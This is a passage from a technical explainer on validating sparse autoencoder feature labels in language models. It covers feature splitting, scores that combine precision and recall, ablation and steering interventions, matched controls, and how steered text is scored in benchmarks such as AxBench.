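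Absorption doesn't explain every gap, since Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. A linear probe is a useful comparison because if it also fails on the instances the feature misses, the model may not represent the concept there.

### Splitting and the five coffee features

In splitting, several features each cover part of a concept. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Either feature alone has low recall for "starts with L", but its misses are easy to describe, whereas absorption leaves exceptions like "short" that are hard to predict.

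Features generally split more in larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a coffee feature had split this way, the labels of the resulting features should at least show which words activate each one.

Ronge and colleagues tested this on the five coffee features in layer 18. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it better than the other labels, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. They rescaled the activations so they could compare features with different ranges, and added them up for each set of words.

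| Label of the feature | Wine and coffee words | General coffee words | Coffee experience words | Café words | Cultural significance words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | **4.16** |
| coffee and coffee-related experiences | **3.38** | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | **1.81** | **4.18** | 3.35 |
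| coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

The highest value in each column is in bold. If the labels were accurate, all five bold values would be on the diagonal. Only two are, and random guessing would put one there on average. The feature for coffee's cultural significance has a lower total on its own words than three of the other features.

These totals don't measure recall, because a few strong activations can outweigh many misses, and ten words per label is a small sample. Still, the mismatch shows that choosing a feature by its label is risky. Results from layer 27 also support this. A feature labeled "words related to coffee" (27/1729) was active only on "frappuccino" and "arabica" among the test words, so its label is much too broad.

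The wine and coffee feature (18/7546) has low totals partly because the test used words without context. It activates on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone, so "words for drinks" would be a poor description of it.

A better description might be "something that a person drinks", which would make both results correct. The feature might instead respond to whatever follows phrases like "cup of" and "drank". "A cup of flour" and "drank in the view" would separate the two explanations, since they contain the phrases but no drink. "She sipped her coffee" would test recall for the new description, since it describes drinking without either phrase.

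### Reject, narrow or group

When recall is too low, the tester can reject the claim, narrow the concept or test several features together.

When a feature misses some instances of a concept, narrowing the rule that describes the feature works if the misses follow a pattern that people would recognize as a concept. For example, "starts with a lowercase l" is a recognizable concept, but "starts with S, except for 'short'" only records what the feature did. The narrower rule also needs testing on new instances, because it was written to fit the old misses.

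When splitting has spread a concept over several features, it makes sense to test them as a group. Chanin and colleagues identified such groups by training probes on the best one, two, three or more features and checking how much each added feature helped. Adding the second feature clearly improved the probe for the letter L but hardly improved the one for N.

Using a group of features can raise recall but lower precision. Suppose three features cover 50%, 30% and 15% of a concept's instances without overlapping, and each is active on a different 0.1% of texts without the concept. Counting the concept as detected when any of them is active raises recall from 50% for the first feature to 95%, but triples the false-positive rate to 0.3%. If the concept occurs in 0.1% of texts, precision falls from 33% to 24%. A large enough group can also match almost any concept on the texts used to choose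 it, so the tester should choose its members on one set of texts and measure on another.

If the group of features passes, the claim applies only to the group as a whole, so the manipulation test must change all its features together. Rejection is right when the misses follow no pattern and no small group of features covers them, or when the intended use needs a single feature that reliably detects the concept.

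### Scores that combine precision and recall

A single score is convenient for comparing several labels or features. The most common one is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The combined score is high only if precision and recall are both high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why both are necessary, using the example of a unit that is active on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the opposite way from usual, so the table swaps them back.

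| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

Suppose a feature activates on all pets and nothing else. Its precision is as high for the label "animal", which is too broad, as for "pet", and its recall is as high for "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. F1 combines precision and recall, so it is highest for the correct label, "pet".

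F1 requires an activation threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing one by summarizing precision and recall across all thresholds. Correlation also needs no threshold, because it compares how strongly the feature activates with whether the concept is present.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores with two sanity checks on units from image and language models. The first check randomly deleted half of the concept's labels, and the second added random labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases, and a score passed if it did so for more than 90% of units. Only F1, intersection over union (the overlap score from network dissection), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve clearly passed. On its own, precision never fell when labels were added, and recall fell for only 46% of units when labels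 were deleted.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which feature and concept agree, failed both checks. Suppose a feature matches a concept perfectly and both are present on 0.1% of tokens. Randomly adding the concept label to an equal number of other tokens lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because nearly all tokens still have neither, but it lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

How the tester samples the texts matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but it failed to detect added labels when half the inputs were the ones that activated the unit most strongly. Simulation scoring also uses a sample with many strongly activating inputs, which helps explain how labels that are too broad can score well. Using texts written to contain the concept can instead favor labels that are too narrow, because other texts in the test may also contain the concept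 without being marked.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and checked how well each score ranked the correct label above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and F1. Cosine similarity has the drawback of depending heavily on a unit's average activation.

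Like intersection over union, F1 doesn't show whether precision or recall is lower. The "starts with S" feature had an F1 of 0.81, which could mean a precision of 100% and a recall of 68%, or the reverse. F1 also depends on how common the concept is, because precision does.

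## Manipulating the feature under control

Because a feature can detect a concept that nothing later uses, the second part of the criterion needs its own experiment, in which the tester:

1. collects prompts on which the feature is active, and others on which it is inactive and the concept would not normally come up;
2. chooses an intervention, a layer and the tokens to change;
3. tries a range of strengths in both directions on practice prompts, and drops those that break the text;
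4. runs the remaining strengths on new prompts, together with control interventions of the same size;
5. generates many continuations for each setting and mixes them up for scoring.

### What each intervention can show

Let $x$ be the model's vector at a token, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it, $f_j$ the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ its decoder direction. The usual interventions all add a multiple of $d_j$, but they differ where the feature is inactive.

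| Intervention | Resulting vector | Effect where the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $\hat{x} - f_j d_j$ | None |
| Clamping to $v$ | $\hat{x} + (v - f_j)\, d_j$ | Adds $v\, d_j$ |
| Steering with coefficient $c$ | $x + c\, d_j$ | Adds $c\, d_j$ |
| Rescaling with coefficient $k$ | $\hat{x} + k f_j d_j$ | None |

Rescaling is the "multiplicative steering" that Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists as a method for future work.

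Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the feature where the feature is active. If ablating a coffee feature on "She ground the beans and brewed a pot of" makes "coffee" less likely as the next word, the model's prediction depended on the feature there. Ablation can't test this on a prompt where the feature is inactive.

Amplifying a feature by clamping or steering tests whether the feature is enough to produce the concept where the concept would otherwise be absent. For example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) clamped refusal features to high values and made a model refuse more unsafe prompts. This shows that the features can produce refusals, but not that the model's ordinary refusals depend on them.

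Steering with a negative coefficient subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the feature was inactive, so, like the negative clamp on the code-error feature, it is not an ablation. Anthropic concedes that additive steering may produce states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

The difference between rescaling and steering also affects how to read the results of Ronge and colleagues, who describe one in their main text and the other in their appendix. Rescaling can't change the first word the model writes if the feature is inactive on the whole prompt. The prompt "My favorite drink is" contains no coffee word, yet turning up the coffee feature (18/9463) changed the first word to "coffee". Rescaling could still have caused this through the start token, where the feature is about as active as on coffee words.

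Their results for the monetary values feature make steering the more likely interpretation. With a coefficient of −10, rescaling would change the feature's start-token activation from 156 to 156 − 1,560 = −1,404, whereas steering would subtract only 10. The model still wrote coherent sentences about a Federal Reserve meeting, which would be surprising after such an extreme change.

If the coffee result came from steering, it is evidence that the feature can introduce coffee where nothing in the prompt calls for it. If it came from rescaling, it shows only what happens when an existing activation gets stronger. Negative coefficients are also ambiguous, because a coefficient of −2 would change an activation of 2.5 to −2.5 under rescaling but to about 0.5 under steering.

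### Why the baseline is the reconstruction

Ablation replaces the model's vector with an edited reconstruction. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, the output would change somewhat even if the tester edited nothing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it. In the notation used here, their measure for a context $c$ is

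$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(\hat{x} - f_j d_j) - \phi^{(c)}(\hat{x}).$$

The function $\phi^{(c)}$ runs the rest of the model and returns the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. A positive entry in $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ means that ablating the feature raised a token's score, so the feature had been lowering it.

Comparing the ablated run with the original model would mix two effects:

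$$\phi^{(c)}(\hat{x} - f_j d_j) - \phi^{(c)}(x) = \underbrace{\Delta_j^{(c)}}_{\text{feature}} + \underbrace{\phi^{(c)}(\hat{x}) - \phi^{(c)}(x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}.$$

In the earlier toy example, the coffee word in a French sentence had $x = (3, 1.5)$ and a reconstruction of (2.5, 1.0). Ablating "coffee" gives (0, 1.0). The change from the reconstruction is (−2.5, 0), which is exactly the coffee feature's contribution. The change from $x$ is (−3, −0.5), so ablating "coffee" would seem to weaken the French part too. Measured from $x$, even ablating a feature that was never active would appear to have an effect.

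Using a larger SAE doesn't remove the problem. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the formula that best fits the error as SAEs grow includes a constant term, so the error levels off above zero.

Alternatively, the tester can add the reconstruction error back after the edit, which gives $x - f_j d_j = (0.5, 1.5)$ on the toy token. The right baseline is then the unmodified model, and the comparison is fair because both runs contain the same error. Adding the error back also keeps the model closer to its normal operation. Hoang and colleagues used this method when they measured how ablation affects accuracy. Steering as defined in the table starts from $x$, so its baseline is also the unmodified model.

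### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it tended to have little influence. They did not measure this systematically, but they did steer three features with the identical label "references to coffee" on the prompt "My favorite drink is":

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
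|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee drinks | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | "Coffee" over and over | Coffee | Margarita |
| 10 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee |
| 20 | Broken text | "A cup of black", with cream | Coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee |
| 50 | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee, then broken text |

Testing only a coefficient of 5 would suggest that the first feature breaks the model, the second works and the third does nothing. But these are separate features that differ in more than their layer, and the one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff". A fair comparison of layers would need features with similar activation patterns and changes of similar relative size.

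The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. Anthropic steered the whole prompt, including the user's question, and notes that this may have affected how the model interpreted the question. Steering only the answer's tokens would avoid this, so it is a better way to test a claim that a feature makes the model write about, say, coffee.

Hoang and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the prompt. Ablating a feature at one position may understate how much the model depends on it, because attention in later layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens where the feature remains active. To test whether the model needs a feature anywhere in a passage, the tester should ablate it at every token.

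### Why coefficients don't compare

A coefficient means little without the length of the vector it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, scaled every decoder direction to length 1 and set the range of coefficients for each model by the average length of its residual stream vectors:

| Model | Largest coefficient | Average vector length | Ratio |
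|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,000 | 1,577 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400 | 772 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 35 | 29% |

A coefficient of 10 is therefore a large intervention on Llama and a negligible one on Qwen. Papers can also use different scales for the same model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering Qwen3-1.7B toward refusal worked best at coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5. If the steering direction had length 1, a coefficient of 0.4 would change a vector of length 1,577 by about 0.03%, so the coefficient presumably multiplies something much larger.

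Features within one SAE also need different steering coefficients. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines a feature's steerability as the smallest coefficient that improves the target behavior by a fixed amount. Features whose decoder directions have many close neighbors needed much smaller coefficients than isolated ones. Suppose the steered feature and a neighbor have unit-length decoder directions with a cosine of 0.6. Steering with a coefficient of 5 then also moves the activation vector by 5 × 0.6 = 3 along the neighbor's direction. If the neighbor promotes the same behavior, a strong effect at a low coefficient comes partly from the neighbor.

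Researchers should ideally report the length of the added vector both as a share of the original vector's length and as a multiple of the feature's highest normal activation. The first number shows how much the intervention disturbs the model, and the second shows whether the added activation is near what the feature reaches in ordinary text.

### When the dose changes the answer

Ronge and colleagues give three cases in which a higher coefficient did not simply produce more of the labeled concept.

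| Label and prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" (16/12285): "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | 1: soccer; 2: tennis |
| "references to the effects of coffee on health" (15/4922): "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | 5: coffee; 6 and 8: hot tea |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" (18/16371): "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | 2, 5 and 10: American Robin |

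The tennis result looks like a detour through soccer. It might also come from using a fixed random seed and one continuation per setting. The sampler in effect draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose interval contains it. Suppose steering doubles the probability of tennis and shrinks the others in proportion:

| | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 40% | 35% | 5% | 20% |
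| With steering | 37.9% | 33.2% | 10% | 18.9% |

If the words are in this order and the number is 0.39, the model writes "baseball" without steering and "soccer" with it, even though the feature did what its label predicts. This is only a possible explanation, because the probabilities are unknown. But other outputs show that small interventions can change a text in irrelevant ways. For example, steering with the "coff" feature in layer 29 at a coefficient of 1 replaced a sentence about memories of mojitos with one about recipes for them. Measuring the probability of "tennis", or sampling a hundred continuations, would settle the question.

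The same problem affects suppression. On the prompt "My ideal breakfast consists of", the unsteered model mentioned a cup of coffee. With the feature for coffee's cultural significance (18/28590), the mention of coffee disappeared at −1, returned at −2 and disappeared again at −5.

In the coffee-and-health case, Ronge and colleagues regard the switch to tea as an early sign that the model was breaking down, and at a coefficient of 8 the text did end in a jumble of words like "grinder" and "filter". But the apparent success at 5 is also incomplete, because that text praises the flavor and aroma of coffee without mentioning health. It supports "coffee" as a label but doesn't test the rest of the label.

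The pigeon feature is the clearest failure because the model produced the same wrong bird, an American Robin, at three strengths. At a coefficient of 10, the text incorrectly gives the bird a wingspan of 97 cm, more than twice a real robin's, and a record speed of 140 mph. Ronge and colleagues nevertheless describe the added details as correct for American Robins. The numbers could be ordinary errors, or the feature could be pushing the output toward the "airborne topics" in its label. It would help to know whether a random direction of the same size also turns the hummingbird into a robin.

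### The sweet spot and off-target effects

Anthropic tested how strongly it could steer features of Claude 3 Sonnet without harming the model's general performance. It steered 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, with nine factors between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, and a test on medical research questions gave a similar result.

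Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, gives an example of steering a feature too strongly. The model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". With the feature for gender bias awareness set to 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead of completing the sentence.

Ronge and colleagues object that preserved accuracy doesn't show that a feature works, since a feature with no effect would also leave accuracy intact. They are right about the accuracy test. In one example from Anthropic's own data, moving from −5 to 5 on the feature for immigrants taking jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. But Anthropic did measure a relevant effect for other features within the same range. The feature for an anti-abortion stance raised the share of anti-abortion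 answers by 50%.

Some features also changed answers outside their labeled topic. The gender bias feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, far more than the immigration feature did.

A correctly labeled feature can still have off-target effects, because the model may associate its concept with other topics. When Durmus used prompts instead of steering, the model gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. The feature may therefore represent an anti-abortion stance that the model links to other conservative views. Comparing the effects of steering with those of such a prompt shows how much of a side effect comes with the concept itself.

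Later work gives less reason to count on a safe range. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found that feature steering substantially reduced performance even when it controlled the target behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, refusals of unsafe requests rose with the coefficient and then fell to near zero, while refusals of harmless requests also rose, to about 52% in one case. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering fine-tuned models against social bias mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which cannot be seen in an overall score. The practice prompts therefore need to include tasks unrelated to the concept.

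### Sweeping the coefficient

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that testing one feature at one strength covers only one cell in a grid of possible interventions. Their grid has three kinds of intervention (one feature, several features together, and random directions), each at a range of coefficients. They used instruction-following versions of the three models in the earlier table. They took the features from introspective questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", which each model tends to answer with its own narrow vocabulary. As controls, they used three practical tasks: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a flat tire.

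One of the Qwen features was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered it on questions like "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each steering coefficient. The diversity row compares the share of distinct words in steered and unsteered answers.

| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
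| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Word diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

If the label were right, turning the feature up should not have reduced the disclaimers. At 500, the model instead wrote contemplatively about pondering the nature of thought. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the direction produces two kinds of output and that the label describes only one.

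A simpler explanation is that the label was wrong from the start. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, was given samples with high activations and asked for a label in the usual way. It produced "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose", which does not mention disclaimers. Under this new label, a tester should expect more contemplation at 500.

They got a cleaner result with a similar feature in Gemma. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed almost as varied as before. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, but the change to "we" is a side effect the label doesn't predict. The 61.1% of answers that still had a disclaimer also used "we", so the "we" voice did not simply replace the disclaimers.

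Two more Qwen features show how to read a sweep. For a feature labeled as humans creating art, the share of texts with philosophical words rose steadily, as one would hope, from 0% at −1,000 to 50% at baseline and 98.6% at 500. For a feature labeled "metaphysical questions", the share fell to 1.4% at 1,000, but 88.9% of the texts at that setting were loops or nonsense, so the fall reflects broken text and isn't evidence about the concept.

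Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features, generating 12,000 texts, and found no other convincing case of a second voice. They don't treat this as an estimate of how rare such cases are, because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the coefficients needed to change its voice.

### Broken text that passes the usual checks

The "flagged as broken" row comes from a typical detector, which flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. The detector does not flag "The cup of coffee, the cup of coffee, the cup of coffee", although only 4 of the 12 words are distinct.

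With the self-disclaimer feature at 500, the detector flagged none of the 96 answers, but only 12 were intact, meaning that they had no repeated five-word phrases and enough distinct words. Amplifying three features together on the practical tasks produced no flagged texts but also no intact ones, with a diversity of 0.35.

Another common check asks how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model. It uses the average negative log-likelihood of the $T$ generated tokens,

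$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens}),$$

where a high value means surprising text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had set a limit of twice the baseline value. One feature made Qwen write ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings" and similar strings, and this passed at 1.3 times the baseline because repetition is easy to predict. The contemplative voice failed at 6.8 times the baseline. A real change of topic or style is surprising to the unsteered model, so this check can reject the very effect that a tester is looking for.

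Word diversity avoids both problems, but it has to be compared with unsteered text on the same prompts, because recipes and instructions repeat phrases even without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen haven't compared their cutoff for intact text with human judgments, so someone should read a sample of the output at every coefficient.

Steering doesn't always damage the text. When a Llama feature labeled as encyclopedic AI capabilities was steered with a coefficient of 10, words from the model's introspective vocabulary appeared in 80% of the soup recipes, 60% of the engine explanations and 50% of the tire instructions, compared with none without steering. Of the steered texts, 83.3% were intact, and their diversity was slightly above the baseline. This is good evidence that the feature can introduce that vocabulary into text on unrelated topics.

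### Controls of the same size

A large enough change to the model's activations will alter the output whatever its direction, so the tester needs a matched control. The right control depends on the intervention.

A randomly chosen feature is useless as a control for ablation because it is usually inactive, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. In Llama Scope, about 50 of 32,768 features are active at a token, so a random one is inactive about 99.8% of the time. Hoang and colleagues instead chose control features that matched the tested features in how often and how strongly they were active. In one task, the prompt paired lists of random words with labels, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Ablating nine features that were active on nearly all such prompts cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated control sets of nine features instead, accuracy averaged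 93.6% across twenty sets.

In the weakest case, a copying task with a different SAE, ablating the chosen features lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, while the controls lowered it by 1.7. Without the controls, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to the chosen features.

For steering, the control is a random direction that distorts the vector equally. If the added vector is perpendicular to $x$ and $\rho$ times as long, the steered vector $x'$ satisfies

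$$\frac{\|x'\|}{\|x\|} = \sqrt{1+\rho^2}, \qquad \cos(x', x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}.$$

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so these formulas fit them well. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured both quantities on Qwen and chose three interventions that nearly match:

| Intervention | Length ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken | Diversity |
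|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at −1,000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features together at −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions at −1,000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

A cosine of 0.64 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 1.2, so the added vector was longer than a typical token's vector. The 63% ratio given earlier is lower, probably because a few very long vectors raise the average length.

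The three features were labeled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing them together produced text that kept the form of a recipe but filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". Random directions almost never did this, and five other sets of three features never did in 360 texts. But the result depends on only seven texts, four of them soup recipes. Random directions are a fair comparison for the kind of effect, but by the more general measures they damaged Qwen about as much as the single feature did.

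The contrast is larger on the other two models. In Gemma, amplifying three features broke 58.3% of the answers to practical tasks, compared with 1.7% for changes of the same size in random directions. In Llama, suppressing three features broke 20.8%, and changes in random directions broke none. These figures are strong evidence that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

### When other features compensate

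Controls guard against seeing an effect that isn't specific to the feature. The opposite error is to miss a real role because other features can take it over, as might have happened with the 37 airplane units. Suppose either of two features is enough for the model to write about coffee:

| Ablated | Continuations that mention coffee |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| Feature A | 78% |
| Feature B | 77% |
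| Both | 20% |

The separate drops add up to only 5 percentage points, but the joint drop is 60. After a failed ablation, the tester should therefore ablate likely substitutes, first alone and then together with the original feature. For the coffee feature in layer 18, the other four coffee features in that layer are obvious candidates.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of the three features in Qwen at −500 left the practical tasks intact, but suppressing all three did not. They infer that the model needs at least some of these features to fill a text with meaningful content.

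Their joint intervention was also bigger, however. The length of the sum of three directions of length 1 depends on the cosines between them, which were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110:

$$\|d_1+d_2+d_3\| = \sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018+0.236+0.110)} \approx 1.91.$$

A joint coefficient of −500 therefore moves the vector by about 955, nearly twice as far as a single feature at −500. Much of the difference between joint and single-feature interventions disappears when they are the same size. On Llama, three features at −10 broke 20.8% of the practical answers, while one feature at −10 broke none. But one feature at −17.9, the same size as the joint intervention, broke 12.5%. Word diversity was also about equally low in the two same-size interventions.

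A more basic problem with inferring that the model needs these features to write a recipe is that there was probably little activation to remove. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected the features because they were more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. Subtracting 500 times each direction pushes the model far below zero on those features, and the damage to the recipes could come from that unusual state. Ablating all three features would test the inference directly. If the recipes stayed intact, that would show the model does not need the features to write them.

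The joint ablations by Hoang and colleagues avoid this problem, because the features were active on the prompts and the controls were sets of the same size. They show that the model relied on the group, but not whether any single feature was necessary. To test features individually, the tester can restore them one at a time while the others remain ablated. If restoring one feature recovers much of the lost performance, that feature can perform the group's function without the others, even if ablating it alone had no visible effect.

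## Measuring the change in output

Matched controls can show that an effect is specific to the feature, but not that it is the effect the label predicts. To show that, the tester needs a measure that changes with the amount of the concept in the output, but not when the text only gets worse or moves to another topic.

### Three measures of the concept

The simplest measure is the probability of tokens chosen in advance. The tester lists tokens that express the concept, adds up their probabilities to get $p$ without the intervention and $p'$ with it, and computes the change in log-odds:

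$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If steering raises the probability of coffee words after "She ordered a" from 5% to 20%, $\Delta$ is about 1.6. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% on another prompt gives the same value. At 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 sampled continuations would have a coffee word at that position, so a tester who only read the texts would probably miss the effect. Calculating $\Delta$ also requires no judge or random sampling.

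This measure covers only the next token and the words on the list. If the model starts to describe a café a sentence later, the measure may show nothing. The list should also include words that a rival explanation predicts, such as "coffin" for a coffee feature.

Topics, styles and attitudes require a second measure, the share of generated texts in which a judge finds the concept. The judge applies the written rule to steered, unsteered and control texts in random order without knowing which is which, because someone who knows that a coffee feature was active might count "a warm mug" as coffee. Broken text reveals strong steering, which is another reason to drop the settings that produce it. The intervention score for labels described earlier is a variant of this measure that uses a model's probability for the label instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

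The third measure is performance on a task that requires the concept. It suits operations such as addition, which no word list could capture. A drop in accuracy is weak evidence because any damage to the model can cause one. A specific wrong answer predicted from the feature's label is much stronger evidence. For example, when Templeton and colleagues manipulated an addition feature, the model gave a sum in place of a product. The tester should therefore count how often the model gives the predicted wrong answer rather than how often it makes any error.

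| Measure | Suits features for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen tokens | Words, spelling, facts with a short answer | Missing effects that appear later or in other words |
| Concept in generated text | Topics, styles, attitudes | Errors by the judge |
| Task performance | Operations and skills | Mistaking general damage for loss of the concept |

### How AxBench scores steered text

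The best-known scoring scheme for steered text comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. The concepts were Neuronpedia labels of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. For each one, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens, and GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

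- Concept: is the concept clearly part of the answer?
- Instruction: is the answer related to what the user asked?
- Fluency: does the text read well?

Wu and colleagues found that the judge needed separate questions about the instruction, the concept and fluency. When a single prompt covered both the instruction and the concept, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. Without the fluency question, a model could score well by producing fragments related to both. The judge's ratings were also much better when it had to explain each one first.

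The total is the harmonic mean of the concept score $c$, the instruction score $i$ and the fluency score $f$:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

with $H = 0$ if any of the three is zero. Suppose a coffee feature is turned up and the user asks for tips for a job interview. The model writes fluently and at length about coffee, with a few remarks that are loosely about interviews. With scores of 2, 1 and 2, the total is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the model forgets the interview altogether, the scores are 2, 0 and 2 and the total is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33.

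SAE features averaged 0.165 on this scale and prompting averaged 0.894. Even a simple steering vector, the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, scored higher than SAE features, at 0.239. An answer scores zero overall if it gets a zero on any question, and otherwise scores between 1 and 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that only 8% to 17% of the SAE-steered answers scored above zero.

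The total doesn't show which question the answers failed. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a helpful answer that mentions coffee, but it matters a lot to someone testing what a feature means. A feature that turned every answer into a fluent essay on coffee would get a total of 0, even though that result would be strong evidence for its label. The tester should count only fluent texts, score them on the concept alone, and compare that score with the score of unsteered answers to the same instructions.

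In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also replaced each labeled feature with the one whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The average detection score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing features that detected the concept much better therefore did not improve their effect on the output, at least as the steering score measures it.

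### The 2026 reply

Wu and colleagues conceded that poor labels explain part of the SAE result, since Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up by labeling features from tagged data instead of having a language model write the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag, using a version of F1 corrected for how common the tag is. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs and steered Gemma 2 9B with a strength chosen separately for each pair.

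On several forums, the features matched AxBench's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 on this model. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better than the features.

Steering came close to prompting on the concept scores alone, which are more relevant to the question of meaning. Removing the filter that selected features for their effect on the output made little difference. Features chosen only because they activate on a topic therefore mostly made the model write about that topic, which is good evidence that some SAE features meet both parts of the criterion.

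This seems to contradict the AxBench result that better detection doesn't improve steering. The results probably differ because of how the concepts were chosen. AxBench fixed a list of concepts and looked for the best feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches among all features and tags. Their result shows that good pairs exist, but not that most concepts or most features have one. They also tuned their method to raise the concept score, but they used only one layer and seven forums to do so, and the method held up on the layer and forums they had left out.

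The judge also made errors, giving a concept score of 0 to some texts that were clearly about the labeled topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o mini did. Such errors make a good feature look weak, so people should read a sample of the texts that scored 0 before the tester rejects a label.

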